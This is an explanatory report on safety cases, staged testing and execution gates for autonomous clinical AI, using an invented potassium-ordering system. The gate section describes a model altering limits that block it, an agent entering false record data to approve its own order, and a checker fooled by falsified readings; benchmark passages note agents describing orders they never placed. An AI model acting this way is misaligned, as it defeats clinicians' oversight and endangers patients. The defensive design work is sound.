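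Filling in the second row reveals a weakness in the action limits. The potassium and kidney results come from the same tube, so if the label is wrong, both belong to somebody else, and a patient with failing kidneys may appear to have healthy ones. The limits block an order when creatinine, a waste product used to measure kidney function, has risen by more than 20%, but not when it has fallen sharply, as it would appear to here. The nurse's wristband check won't catch the error either, because the dose is going to the patient named on the order. The hospital could close much of this gap by also blocking the order after a sharp fall in creatinine.

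A duplicate order is less worrying than it looks. If a doctor added the 48 mmol that the Worcestershire guideline recommends, the patient would get 72 mmol in total, which is still less than the 80 mmol that Augusta's protocol gives for the same result. The danger is much greater if the patient's kidneys are also failing, so the hospital has to consider the rows together.

Hazard log scores from different hospitals can be hard to compare. The training company Safehand finds in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that people differ in how they interpret two headings in NHS England's template, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". One hospital might score the initial risk of giving a dose to the wrong patient as if nurses never checked wristbands, while another might count that check as an existing control and start from a lower score. Their logs would then show different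 reductions in risk for the same software.

### SACE: arguing about the whole system

The NHS standards require a safety case but offer little help with arguing about software that makes its own decisions. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for this, both with reusable argument templates. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the whole system in eight stages:

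1. Define the operating context: what the system may do alone, the conditions it will meet, and the situations it will have to handle.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which defines "sufficiently safe" and specifies how the system must behave to prevent each hazardous scenario.
4. Turn those rules into safety requirements for each part of the system.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
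6. Look for new failures that the design itself introduces.
7. Plan for operation outside the defined context, including how the system will recognize that it has left it.
8. Test whether the finished system meets its requirements.

Stage 2 is the most distinctive. For each decision, the team lists what is really happening, what the system believes is happening, and each option open to it. Applied to potassium, with all levels in mmol/L, this gives combinations such as:

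| True potassium | Result the software receives | What the software does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.2 | Orders a dose | Safe if the other limits hold |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | Nothing | Treatment is delayed |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | Orders a dose | Hazardous: the patient needs a doctor |
| 4.2 | 3.2 | Orders a dose | Unnecessary dose, hazardous if the kidneys are failing |
| 3.2 | 4.2 | Nothing | Nobody treats the low potassium |

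The second row is easy to overlook because people tend to think of inaction as safe. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump that correctly detects rising blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged.

Stage 3 requires a definition of "sufficiently safe", but the method does not supply one. The potassium system's accepted rate of 1% would mean about four inappropriate orders a week, and the hospital has to justify that rate. It could compare the rate with how often its own doctors order potassium inappropriately, but Hawkins and colleagues caution that people may judge the risk of an autonomous system differently from that of its conventional equivalent, so the comparison may not be enough to justify the rate.

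SACE covers only the work done before a system goes into use. The July 2026 revision mainly changed the verification stage and kept that restriction.

### AMLAS: arguing about a trained model

The second York method examines a single machine-learning component. If the potassium system used only written rules, there would be nothing for it to examine. But suppose the hospital added a trained model to spot blood samples contaminated by fluid from a drip. The team could then follow the six stages that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*:

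1. Scope the model's role. The team records how a missed contaminated sample could lead to a wrong order, and which later checks might catch it.
2. Write safety requirements that someone can measure. These must cover performance, such as the share of contaminated samples the model detects, and robustness, such as whether it still works with a different laboratory analyzer.
3. Manage the data. The team shows that the samples are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. It keeps separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
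4. Train the model, and explain the choice of model and training method.
5. Verify the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deploy it. The team tests the model inside the real system, records what it has assumed about that system, and plans how to detect when an assumption fails.

Two medical examples in the guidance show why the data need their own stage. In the data used to train a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, so the model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy for women. In an eye-disease study, three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The same model made 30% fewer errors when judged against the final labels, so a hospital that relied on the majority vote would have misjudged it even if the software had no faults.

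AMLAS creates a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), in which a separate team applied it to automatic braking for pedestrians, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS also has a narrow scope, because it was designed for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning rather than generative AI such as large language models. A hospital that gave the potassium task to a language-model agent could use SACE for the whole system, but would have to adapt AMLAS for the language model, which is the part most likely to behave unexpectedly.

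### What the AI Clinician analysis found

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the choices that earn the highest reward, to learn from records of past treatment. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

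In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the AI Clinician's developers called it "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use. They also described limiting the software to treatments that clinicians gave relatively often, as a safety measure.

A later analysis suggests that this measure was too weak. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS principles to the same software. They defined four hazardous decisions with help from expert clinicians and counted them in 984,269 data points from intensive care records.

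| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Data points with this condition | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

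Clinicians made three of these decisions in more than a third of the situations where they could. A model allowed to make any decision clinicians often make can therefore make these three.

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios, and the difference in the "no fluid" scenario could be due to chance. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for every hazardous decision. Across all the data, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

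That is an improvement, but the retrained software still chose the hazardous option in roughly one in eight situations where it was available. The penalty discourages that choice but doesn't rule it out. An execution gate could block both kinds of overdose, but it couldn't help patients who got too little treatment, because it can only block orders, not add missing ones.

Some of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions may also have been right. A patient with a brain hemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may leave low pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients near the end of life but expected some remained. They did not test whether avoiding the four decisions improved patients' outcomes, and they left out the parts of AMLAS that cover data management and deployment. Their analysis is a worked example of part of a safety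 case, and they describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient.

### What the SAM project added

The SAM project worked on a more direct form of delegation, the autonomous control of intravenous medication in intensive care. Its guidance, *2.6 Handling change during operation*, published by the University of York, uses software that adjusts an insulin infusion as an example. The guidance gives design advice but does not report a trial.

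The project team shares FDA's concern that clinicians will lose track of the patient, so it first trains staff in the software's weaknesses and maps how care happens in practice, which may differ from the written procedure. The team then analyzes how the AI could contribute to harm, decides who or what will monitor it, and writes a procedure for handing control back to staff.

That procedure has a soft limit, which warns that a handover may be near, and a hard limit, which the system must never exceed. It also specifies what the pump does while it waits for somebody to take over, and for how long. Staff rehearse the handover in simulations and then on the ward. The hospital reviews any real handover that goes wrong or nearly does, and considers what it means for the safety case.

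The AI Clinician analysis looked for dangerous decisions by the software. SAM's approach could also find hazards that arise even when all the software's decisions are correct. For example, a nurse might take over an infusion without knowing why the dose has doubled. With the potassium system, a doctor might receive a message about a late repeat test without knowing that software ordered a dose.

### What delegation adds to the argument

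When a doctor confirms every order, the safety case can list that doctor as a control against almost any hazard. In the potassium system's hazard log, a doctor would be an imperfect extra control in all five rows. Delegation removes that control, so the hospital can't simply reuse an argument written for a system that waits for confirmation. It has to show that the remaining controls are enough. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point in the AMLAS guidance, where a developer of cancer-screening software must record how closely an independent clinician examines the software's output.

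Delegation also requires people to settle questions of judgment earlier. A doctor following a standard that calls for replacing potassium "with caution" in kidney disease can interpret that for each patient. Software needs a number, so the designers and clinicians have to choose one and defend it. The potassium system's filtration limit of 60 mL/min is one such choice, and the hospital would use the safety case to explain why the limit is 60 rather than 45.

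Liu and Liu propose an autonomy safety case, which bases the AI's authority to act on evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If the conditions for that authority are not met, the hospital withholds the action, moves it to a lower level of autonomy, or suspends it.

For the potassium system, the sub-claims would then become conditions of use. If a ward began missing many repeat tests, the third sub-claim would no longer hold there, and the software could go back to preparing orders for a doctor to confirm (A2) on that ward alone. If the laboratory replaced its analyzer, the hospital could suspend automatic orders everywhere until it had checked the new analyzer's results. Either decision is easier if the safety case sets the threshold in advance, because staff will depend on the system by the time the decision has to be made.

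In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu add that a change in a patient's condition can make software unsuitable for that patient, even if the software itself has not changed. The safety case therefore has to explain when the software's permission to act ends for an individual patient as well as for a ward.

These are proposals, and their illustrative scenarios do not show that delegated action is safe. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether the scheme is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care.

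### Whether a safety case can be trusted

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this among the main criticisms of the method. Others are that writers get little guidance on building a good argument and that the format handles uncertainty badly.

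The best-known safety case failure involved a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

There are similar complaints in health care. Mawson (2026), in *How tick-box compliance risks patients' lives*, argues that both developers and the organizations that adopt their software treat compliance as a box to tick. Mawson is a clinical safety officer who runs a consultancy in the field, and so has both relevant experience and a commercial interest. Participants in NHS England's focus groups also judged the current ways of enforcing the standards insufficient. These sources don't measure how many hospital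 safety cases are poor, but people who work with the standards evidently don't think a completed document proves careful work.

One remedy is to ask someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument. In SACE, a suitably qualified independent person can review the list of hazardous scenarios. For the potassium system, the hospital could ask a kidney specialist to describe a patient who meets every limit but would still be harmed. A reviewer given that task is more likely to find the mislabelled tube than one asked to approve a document.

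Writers can also state their doubts. The York templates mark points where the team must argue separately for its confidence in a piece of evidence, such as the completeness of the hazard list. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why arguments about autonomous AI remain uncertain, and concludes that a combination of extensions to the usual methods may partly reduce the gaps.

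Even a good safety case can go out of date. According to Paterson and colleagues, the developers of an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer had to reopen their hazard analysis when a hospital deployed it. They had not foreseen that the tool might correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring to keep a safety case current. Online monitoring checks the running model against its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to another mode if the model fails them. Offline monitoring tracks wider changes, such as a new way of working on the ward, that might make the requirements themselves wrong. *ACCESS* (2024) applies the same idea in a method built around an evolving safety case, and demonstrates it on an underwater vehicle.

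A hospital could apply both kinds to the potassium system. Each week it could compare the share of repeat tests done on time with the figure in the safety case, and every few months its clinical safety officer could review the hazard log with ward staff. But the feedback effect can make live data misleading as well. One of the open questions Paterson and colleagues list is how to monitor a system so that the evidence stays valid throughout the system's life.

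## Testing before release and widening autonomy in stages

Three of the four sub-claims in the potassium system's safety case still lack evidence, and no single test can provide it for all three. Tests on old records are inexpensive and harm nobody, but they can't show how patients and staff will respond to the software's orders. A hospital can learn that only by letting the software act, which is a reason to widen its authority in stages.

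### What each stage can show

The table applies six stages to the potassium system, which is invented and is not clinical advice.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past records | Runs the software on old results | Whether the software keeps to its limits across thousands of cases | How patients would have responded |
| 2. Simulated patients | Feeds in made-up cases and deliberate faults | How the software handles rare dangers | Dangers that nobody thought to simulate |
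| 3. Shadow mode | Runs the software on live data but carries out none of its orders | Whether the live data are good enough, and what the software would order | The effects of its orders on patients and staff |
| 4. Approval of every action | Has a doctor confirm each order | Whether nurses give the dose and the repeat test happens | What happens when nobody checks beforehand |
| 5. Review soon after each action | Lets the software order alone, and has a clinician check each order within two hours | The effects of acting without approval | How well staff notice errors once most orders go unchecked |
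| 6. Review of a random sample | Has clinicians check 10% of orders | The error rate over months | Most individual errors |

At 60 eligible alerts a day, two years of records would contain about 43,800 alerts, and a program can check every resulting order against the action limits. The hospital has to reconstruct each record as it stood when the result arrived. If a doctor added a diagnosis of kidney disease on the day of discharge, a test on the finished record would give the software information that was not available when it had to act.

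Simulated cases can cover dangers that rarely appear in old records, such as a mislabelled tube or two orders in the same second. In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu propose two kinds of stress test. One introduces an outside problem, such as a patient who suddenly deteriorates or a tool that stops working. The other starts from a problem the agent created, such as a missing reminder for a test that is still due. They would also interrupt the agent at random and hand the case to a clinician, then measure how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility and whether they find the unfinished work. Liu and Liu have not yet tried these proposals in practice.

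An agent also needs to be tested as a whole, because its planner, memory and tools may each work alone but fail in combination. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with how the systems behave. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, which matters a lot to a hospital that plans to run one for years.

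### How agents perform on health-record tasks

If the hospital wants to use a language-model agent, it can look at public benchmarks before running its own tests. The best known, MedAgentBench, consists mostly of single-step tasks, and the strongest agents now complete nearly all of them. *PhysicianBench* is harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. It passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

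The best model's 46% in May 2026 was for a single attempt, and it passed only 28% of the tasks on all three of its attempts. In November, *InclusionMed* (2026) reported results for newer models, including these five:

| Model | Tasks passed | Action checkpoints failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 13.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 26.8% |
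| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 19.6% |

Each model had one attempt at each task, so chance could move a score by nine or ten points either way. The order of the top three therefore means little, but the rise from 46% to 62% in six months is probably real.

The last column matters most for software that acts, because it shows how often the right order was missing from the record. In May, the analysis of two leading models found that they often described the correct order in the note without placing it. A doctor reading that note would assume the patient was getting the drug.

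A pass rate can also hide inconsistency. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. At the more random of two settings, one model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 the dose, the recorded value or another clinical detail changed. For 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark recorded the same failure every time, so its results did not show the variation. Both models in the study were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and the leading models may be much more consistent. A hospital can easily repeat the check on the model it plans to use.

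Agents do worse when they use the record's screens with a mouse and keyboard than when they have a direct data connection. In *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra passed all 30 tasks taken from MedAgentBench but only one of ten from *PhysicianBench*. Another model reported a patient's breathing rate as 18, the upper limit of the normal range, when it was actually 30. HealthRex's developers built *SimEHR*, a simulation of commercial record screens, because they think scores on clean, well-formatted data are weak evidence of performance on a real chart.

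Medical knowledge doesn't guarantee safe actions either. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tested 16 models on simulated primary care patients, and leading models with high diagnostic accuracy broke safety rules in more than half of the high-risk cases. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for benchmarks to assess the safety of the process as well as the final output.

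None of these scores predicts how often an agent would get the potassium task wrong, because that task is much narrower than a specialist consultation. They can be used to rule out weak models, but the hospital has to base permission to act on its own tests.

### What shadow mode has found

Researchers also call shadow mode a silent trial. According to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, a recent review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

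*The silent trial* shows the value of running a model silently on live patients before release, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. The paper describes a model that detects kidney blockage in infants. In development, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one. On live patients that fell to 50%, no better than chance. The live patients differed from the original ones in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further silent datasets. The bad predictions affected nobody's care because no clinician saw them.

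Hospitals can also use shadow mode to adjust a system before release. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that ran its X-ray software silently, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the DCB0160 safety case.

Shadow mode alone does not show whether clinicians will act on a system's alerts, so a system can do well in it and still change little in practice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert for serious concerns. It also ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that in the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved only slightly less often than those who could not. Penda judged the alerts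 to be generally good, so it coached staff to act on them.

The gap is wider for software that places orders. Suppose the potassium system proposes a dose at 9 a.m. and the doctor orders one at 11. The evening's blood test reflects the doctor's dose, so the software's next proposal does too. From then on, the shadow record does not show what would have happened if the software had placed the orders. Shadow mode also cannot show whether doctors will pay less attention to potassium once they know that software handles it. Reduced attention could harm a patient with a result of 2.9, which is outside the software's limits and needs a doctor.

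In shadow mode, the hospital can see what happens to patients who meet every limit but get no potassium from their doctors, which it can't do once the software is treating them. If most of these patients return to normal untreated, many of the software's doses would have been unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

### Why agreement with doctors is a weak measure

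In shadow mode, it is easiest to count how often the software and the doctor choose the same action. This agreement rate can mislead because doctors differ among themselves. Suppose two doctors would each order potassium for 90% of eligible patients, and their exceptions are unrelated. They would agree with each other in 82% of cases (both order in 81%, and neither does in 1%). Software that ordered potassium for every eligible patient, without any judgment, would agree with each doctor in 90% of cases.

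Agreement is also different from a good outcome. Software that copied the doctors' hazardous decisions in the AI Clinician's records would have scored well.

Reviewers learn more from examining the cases where the software and the doctor disagreed. The hospital could show two reviewers the software's proposal and the doctor's decision without revealing which is which, and ask them to grade how much harm each could do. A third person could then look for facts that were missing from the record at the time and find out what happened to the patient. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an early outcome linked to the one that matters. For potassium, that early outcome might be the next day's level.

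### How many clean cases are enough

A hospital may run a system on hundreds of patients without a serious event and conclude that it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

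Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious event | Rates the hospital can rule out | Time at 60 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 4 days |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 21 days |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 50 days |
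| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 500 days |

The first two rows match the number of patients that Utah's renewal pilot would have covered by the end of its first and second phases. Even if the first phase had no serious events, the true rate of serious harm could still be one patient in 100. A single serious event raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases, or 79 days, to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

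These figures assume that cases are independent, but software errors tend to come in batches. A faulty laboratory analyzer could affect every result for a day. If cases on the same day had a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction would reduce 3,000 cases to an effective sample of roughly 760.

The hospital must also detect every serious event. If it detects only half, the limit doubles, and it needs 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. In the last stage, clinicians review only six orders a day. Unless another check would reveal a serious event, only the reviewed orders count toward the 3,000, which would take 500 days to reach.

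Finally, nothing important can change while the hospital is counting cases. It can't add 1,500 clean cases from an old model to 1,500 from a new one and treat them as 3,000 cases from the same system.

### Criteria for moving on

Inappropriate orders are more common than serious events, so the hospital can measure their rate sooner. In 600 proposed orders, it would expect six inappropriate ones at the accepted rate of 1% and 18 at the unacceptable rate of 3%. If the pass mark is ten or fewer inappropriate orders found by reviewers, a system with a true rate of 1% would fail about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 3% of the time.

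The hospital should set these criteria before testing starts. The ones below are invented, like the system.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past records | The hospital has approved the action limits and hazard log | No order breaks a limit in two years of results | Clinical safety officer |
| 2. Simulated patients | The team has fixed the software version | The software blocks or escalates every fault that its controls should catch, on repeated runs | Clinical safety officer |
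| 3. Shadow mode | The live data feed works and reviewers have time | Reviewers find at most 10 inappropriate orders in 600, and none likely to cause serious harm | Medication safety committee |
| 4. Approval of every order | Staff have had training and can switch the software off | The next 600 orders meet the same standard, and at least 95% of repeat tests happen on time | Medication safety committee |
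| 5. Review within two hours | A reviewer is available whenever the software may act | 3,000 orders cause no serious event, and at most 1.5% are inappropriate | Medical director, on the committee's advice |
| 6. Random sample | The director has accepted the remaining risk in writing | No end point; the system returns to an earlier stage if results worsen | Medical director |

In stage 4, any order that a doctor rejects as inappropriate counts against the software, even though the patient never got the dose. Otherwise the doctor's vigilance would make the software look safer than it is. Some doctors will approve by reflex, so a pharmacist should check the orders separately.

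Stage 5 needs a rule for stopping quickly. The hospital could suspend the software if reviewers find four inappropriate orders in one day. If the true rate of inappropriate orders is 1%, this would happen by chance less than once in 300 days, but at 3% it would happen about every nine or ten days.

Reviewing all 60 orders takes as long in stage 5 as approving them did in stage 4, so the hospital saves little staff time until stage 6. Managers will therefore want to cut stage 5 short. The developer can supply evidence, but neither the developer nor the team that built the system should have a vote on moving to the next stage.

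*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a similar route for surgical AI. Before the software leaves shadow mode, its developers must document stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. Ethics boards also require checks for bias between patient groups. The potassium system needs the same check, for example in patients over 80.

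### Randomized trials of systems that act

A system can meet all these criteria without benefiting patients. To find out whether it helps, the hospital has to compare it with ordinary care. Liu and Liu recommend comparing early users with similar patients whom people are managing at the same time, because a comparison with the software's own past performance would miss a fault present from the start. Randomization makes the comparison fairer because it does not depend on investigators knowing every way the groups differ.

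The simplest design randomizes patients. When an eligible result arrives, a computer assigns the patient either to the software or to an ordinary message to the doctor. But the same doctors care for both groups, and if they get used to the software ordering potassium, they may overlook patients in the comparison group. That would make the software look better than it is.

Randomizing wards avoids much of that mixing. It takes more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and tend to resemble one another. A hospital with only eight wards could also easily end up with two unequal groups.

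A hospital can also randomly choose which weeks the software is on and which weeks it is off. Each ward then serves as its own comparison, but a low result might go untreated in an "off" week because staff assume the software has dealt with it. In a stepped-wedge trial, the hospital turns the software on in one ward at a time, in random order, until every ward has it. This suits a hospital that has already decided on a gradual rollout, but the analysis has to separate the software's effect from anything else that changed over those months.

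The choice of outcome largely determines how long the trial takes. Suppose half of patients return to a normal potassium level within 24 hours under ordinary care. A trial that randomizes patients needs about 385 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. Eligible alerts would supply that many in less than two weeks if each came from a different patient. The trial needs about 4,700 in each group, or five months of alerts, to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1% in the share of patients whose potassium goes above 5.3.

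A short trial could therefore show that the software corrects potassium while revealing almost nothing about its dangers. Improving a patient's measurements also may not improve their outcome, as the ACTiVE ventilator trial showed. A larger trial should count abnormal heart rhythms, unplanned transfers to intensive care and days in hospital. It should also follow patients just outside the action limits, who may be harmed if staff become less watchful.

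An independent committee should be able to stop the trial under rules agreed before it starts. If the committee checks the results five times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that does not exist, so the threshold for declaring success early has to be stricter. The committee can stop for harm on weaker evidence. One patient with a dangerously high potassium level after an automatic order should be enough to pause the software while someone investigates.

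### What to test again after a change

How far back the hospital has to go depends on what has changed.

| Change | Restart from |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions to a language model | Past records |
| Looser action limits, such as a lower kidney threshold | Past records, for the newly eligible patients |
| Upgrade of the record system | Simulated patients, then shadow mode |
| New laboratory analyzer | Shadow mode, after running the same blood samples on both analyzers |
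| Another ward | Shadow mode on that ward |
| Fewer rounds of blood collection | Approval of every order, until repeat tests are on time again |

The last change does not alter the software, and a test of the model alone would not detect any problem. But when blood tests are done later, staff also find a wrong dose later.

A system can also return to an earlier stage if it performs poorly. On the imaging platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), a model that breaches its monitoring limits returns to silent mode to be validated again. If that doesn't solve the problem, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. For software that acts, Liu and Liu say that authority should not return automatically when a measurement improves. A person has to decide to restore it and specify what the software may do and for how long.

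A new model also resets the count of clean cases. In the potassium example, shadow mode and approval take at least ten days each and stage 5 takes 50, so a hospital that changed models every two months would never reach random-sample review. The hospital would do better to keep one version for a year or more, or to use a fixed rule, which changes only when somebody rewrites it.

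## Limiting each action and handing control back to staff

Software that has passed every stage of testing will still occasionally propose a wrong order. A safeguard has to stop that order before it reaches the patient, and staff have to take over when the software can no longer operate safely.

### One potassium order through the execution gate

At 9:40 a.m., a ward patient's potassium result comes back at 3.2 mmol/L. Within seconds the software proposes 24 mmol of oral potassium and a repeat test. (The system, the patient and all the limits here are invented and are not clinical advice.) The proposal goes to the execution gate, which looks up the facts in the record for itself. It runs these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

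| Check | What the gate finds | What would stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Data freshness | Sample taken at 8:10 a.m., no quality warning | A sample 4 or more hours old, or a laboratory warning |
| Patient match | Same hospital number on the result, the order and the admission; potassium was 3.6 yesterday | A different number, or a fall of more than 1.0 |
| Exclusions | Filtration rate of 78 mL/min, normal magnesium, no excluded illness or drug | Any exclusion, or a missing value |
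| Dose cap | One oral dose of 24 mmol | A larger dose, or an intravenous one |
| Earlier orders | One this stay, two days ago, with its repeat result back | An order in the last 24 hours, two already this stay, or a repeat result still outstanding |
| Permission state | Active for this ward and this software version | Suspended or narrowed permission |

If the order passes, the gate writes the dose and the repeat test to the record together, so the patient cannot get one without the other. If the order fails, the gate sends a doctor the reason, because the patient may still need treatment.

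As the gate writes an order, it checks again whether a doctor has just placed a potassium order. Each proposal also carries a number that the gate accepts only once. Otherwise, the software could try again after a lost network confirmation and give the patient two doses.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter version for AI that prescribes controlled drugs. The health record, a drug-interaction checker and a license register would each sign a statement about the specific request, and the gate would release the prescription only if it had all three. The agent could not substitute its own summary of the record, and the statements would expire, so an old clearance would not count.

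An AI agent can still complete a task after a gate refuses one of its requests. *ADF-EA* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it, sometimes starting from an out-of-date reading of the door. The gate rejected 58 requests from one model and 62 from another before they took effect. The agents still completed the tasks that were possible, in some cases by refreshing the old reading first. In the same way, a hospital gate could reject a five-hour-old potassium result and request a new sample.

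A gate can also block too much. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions. Applying its drug safety check to every kind of task lowered the system's score by 13.8 points in a 50-case test, because it refused harmless requests that merely mentioned drugs. If the potassium gate is too strict, doctors get the work back, so the hospital should count unnecessary refusals as well as bad orders.

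### Why the gate must sit outside the model

A separate program that enforces the limits with fixed rules gives the same result for the same facts every time, and testers can try it on thousands of cases just above and below each limit. A developer could instead write the limits into a language model's instructions. The model would usually follow them, but nobody can test every note and conversation that might lead it to break them.

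A separate gate is also easier to repair. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, divide the work among one part that proposes actions, another that scores their safety and a third that enforces the rules. When staff discover a new kind of failure, they can often correct the safety check without retraining the model. The design also halts an action if the safety score is too uncertain or reviewers have audited too few similar cases. Malomgré and Simoens have so far run it only in two demonstrations, neither involving patients.

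Only the gate should hold the credentials for placing orders, because these limits don't work if the model has another route to the patient's record. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to medical devices by using fixed logic to determine which data the model can reach and what effect its proposals can have. Its tests covered feasibility, not clinical safety.

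The model must not be able to change the gate either. A model trained to complete tasks may change a limit that blocks it, and a faulty model may do so by accident. Liu and Liu would also stop the agent from changing the evidence that the gate relies on. If the agent could enter "no heart disease" in the record and the gate then relied on that entry, the agent would in effect be approving its own order.

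Even a well-protected safety checker can't correct false data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes tests in which two AI models set power limits on a simulated electricity grid and could consult a safety checker. When the checker was optional, one model used it in 93% of runs and the other in all of them. Making it compulsory did not clearly reduce unsafe actions. One model took 10 unsafe actions out of 164 in one condition and 12 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the compulsory condition, every unsafe action must have got past the checker. Some test cases contained falsified readings or wrong labels, similar to a mislabelled blood tube in a hospital.

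### What developers have built so far

Of four current designs, only UpDoc's insulin software is supported by a patient trial, and that trial tested a predecessor. ClinGuard has bench-test results. Atman Health and Stanford University have federal awards and plans, but no results yet for the systems described here.

UpDoc's software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment rule. The patient reports glucose readings and symptoms to a conversation service by voice or text, and the software calculates doses from the clinician's plan. The clinician decides on the plan for each patient but does not approve each dose change. The hypothetical potassium system would be more like UpDoc's if a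 doctor had to switch it on for each patient.

The FDA cleared the software in December 2025 without a clinical study. The clearance lets the company make certain updates, provided the same inputs always produce the same dose. The trial of the forerunner had 32 participants. Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Alexa, manage my diabetes* says that half of them received a smart speaker loaded with their own insulin protocol. Desang reports that this group reached their optimal dose in 15 days, compared with 56 for standard care, and that 81.3% achieved glucose control, compared with 25%. These are large gains, but with 16 people in each group the difference in glucose control is 13 people against 4, and the trial was too small to measure how often the software gives a dangerous dose. Two of the trial's authors founded UpDoc, according to Stanford Medicine (2024).

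Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, argues that with fixed dosing rules, the main danger shifts to the conversation with the patient. If a patient says "one eighty" and the software records 118, the rule will work as designed but give the wrong dose. Reading the number back to the patient helps, but it can't catch a symptom that the software missed altogether. Shrestha writes for a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, though this warning does little to promote its customers' products.

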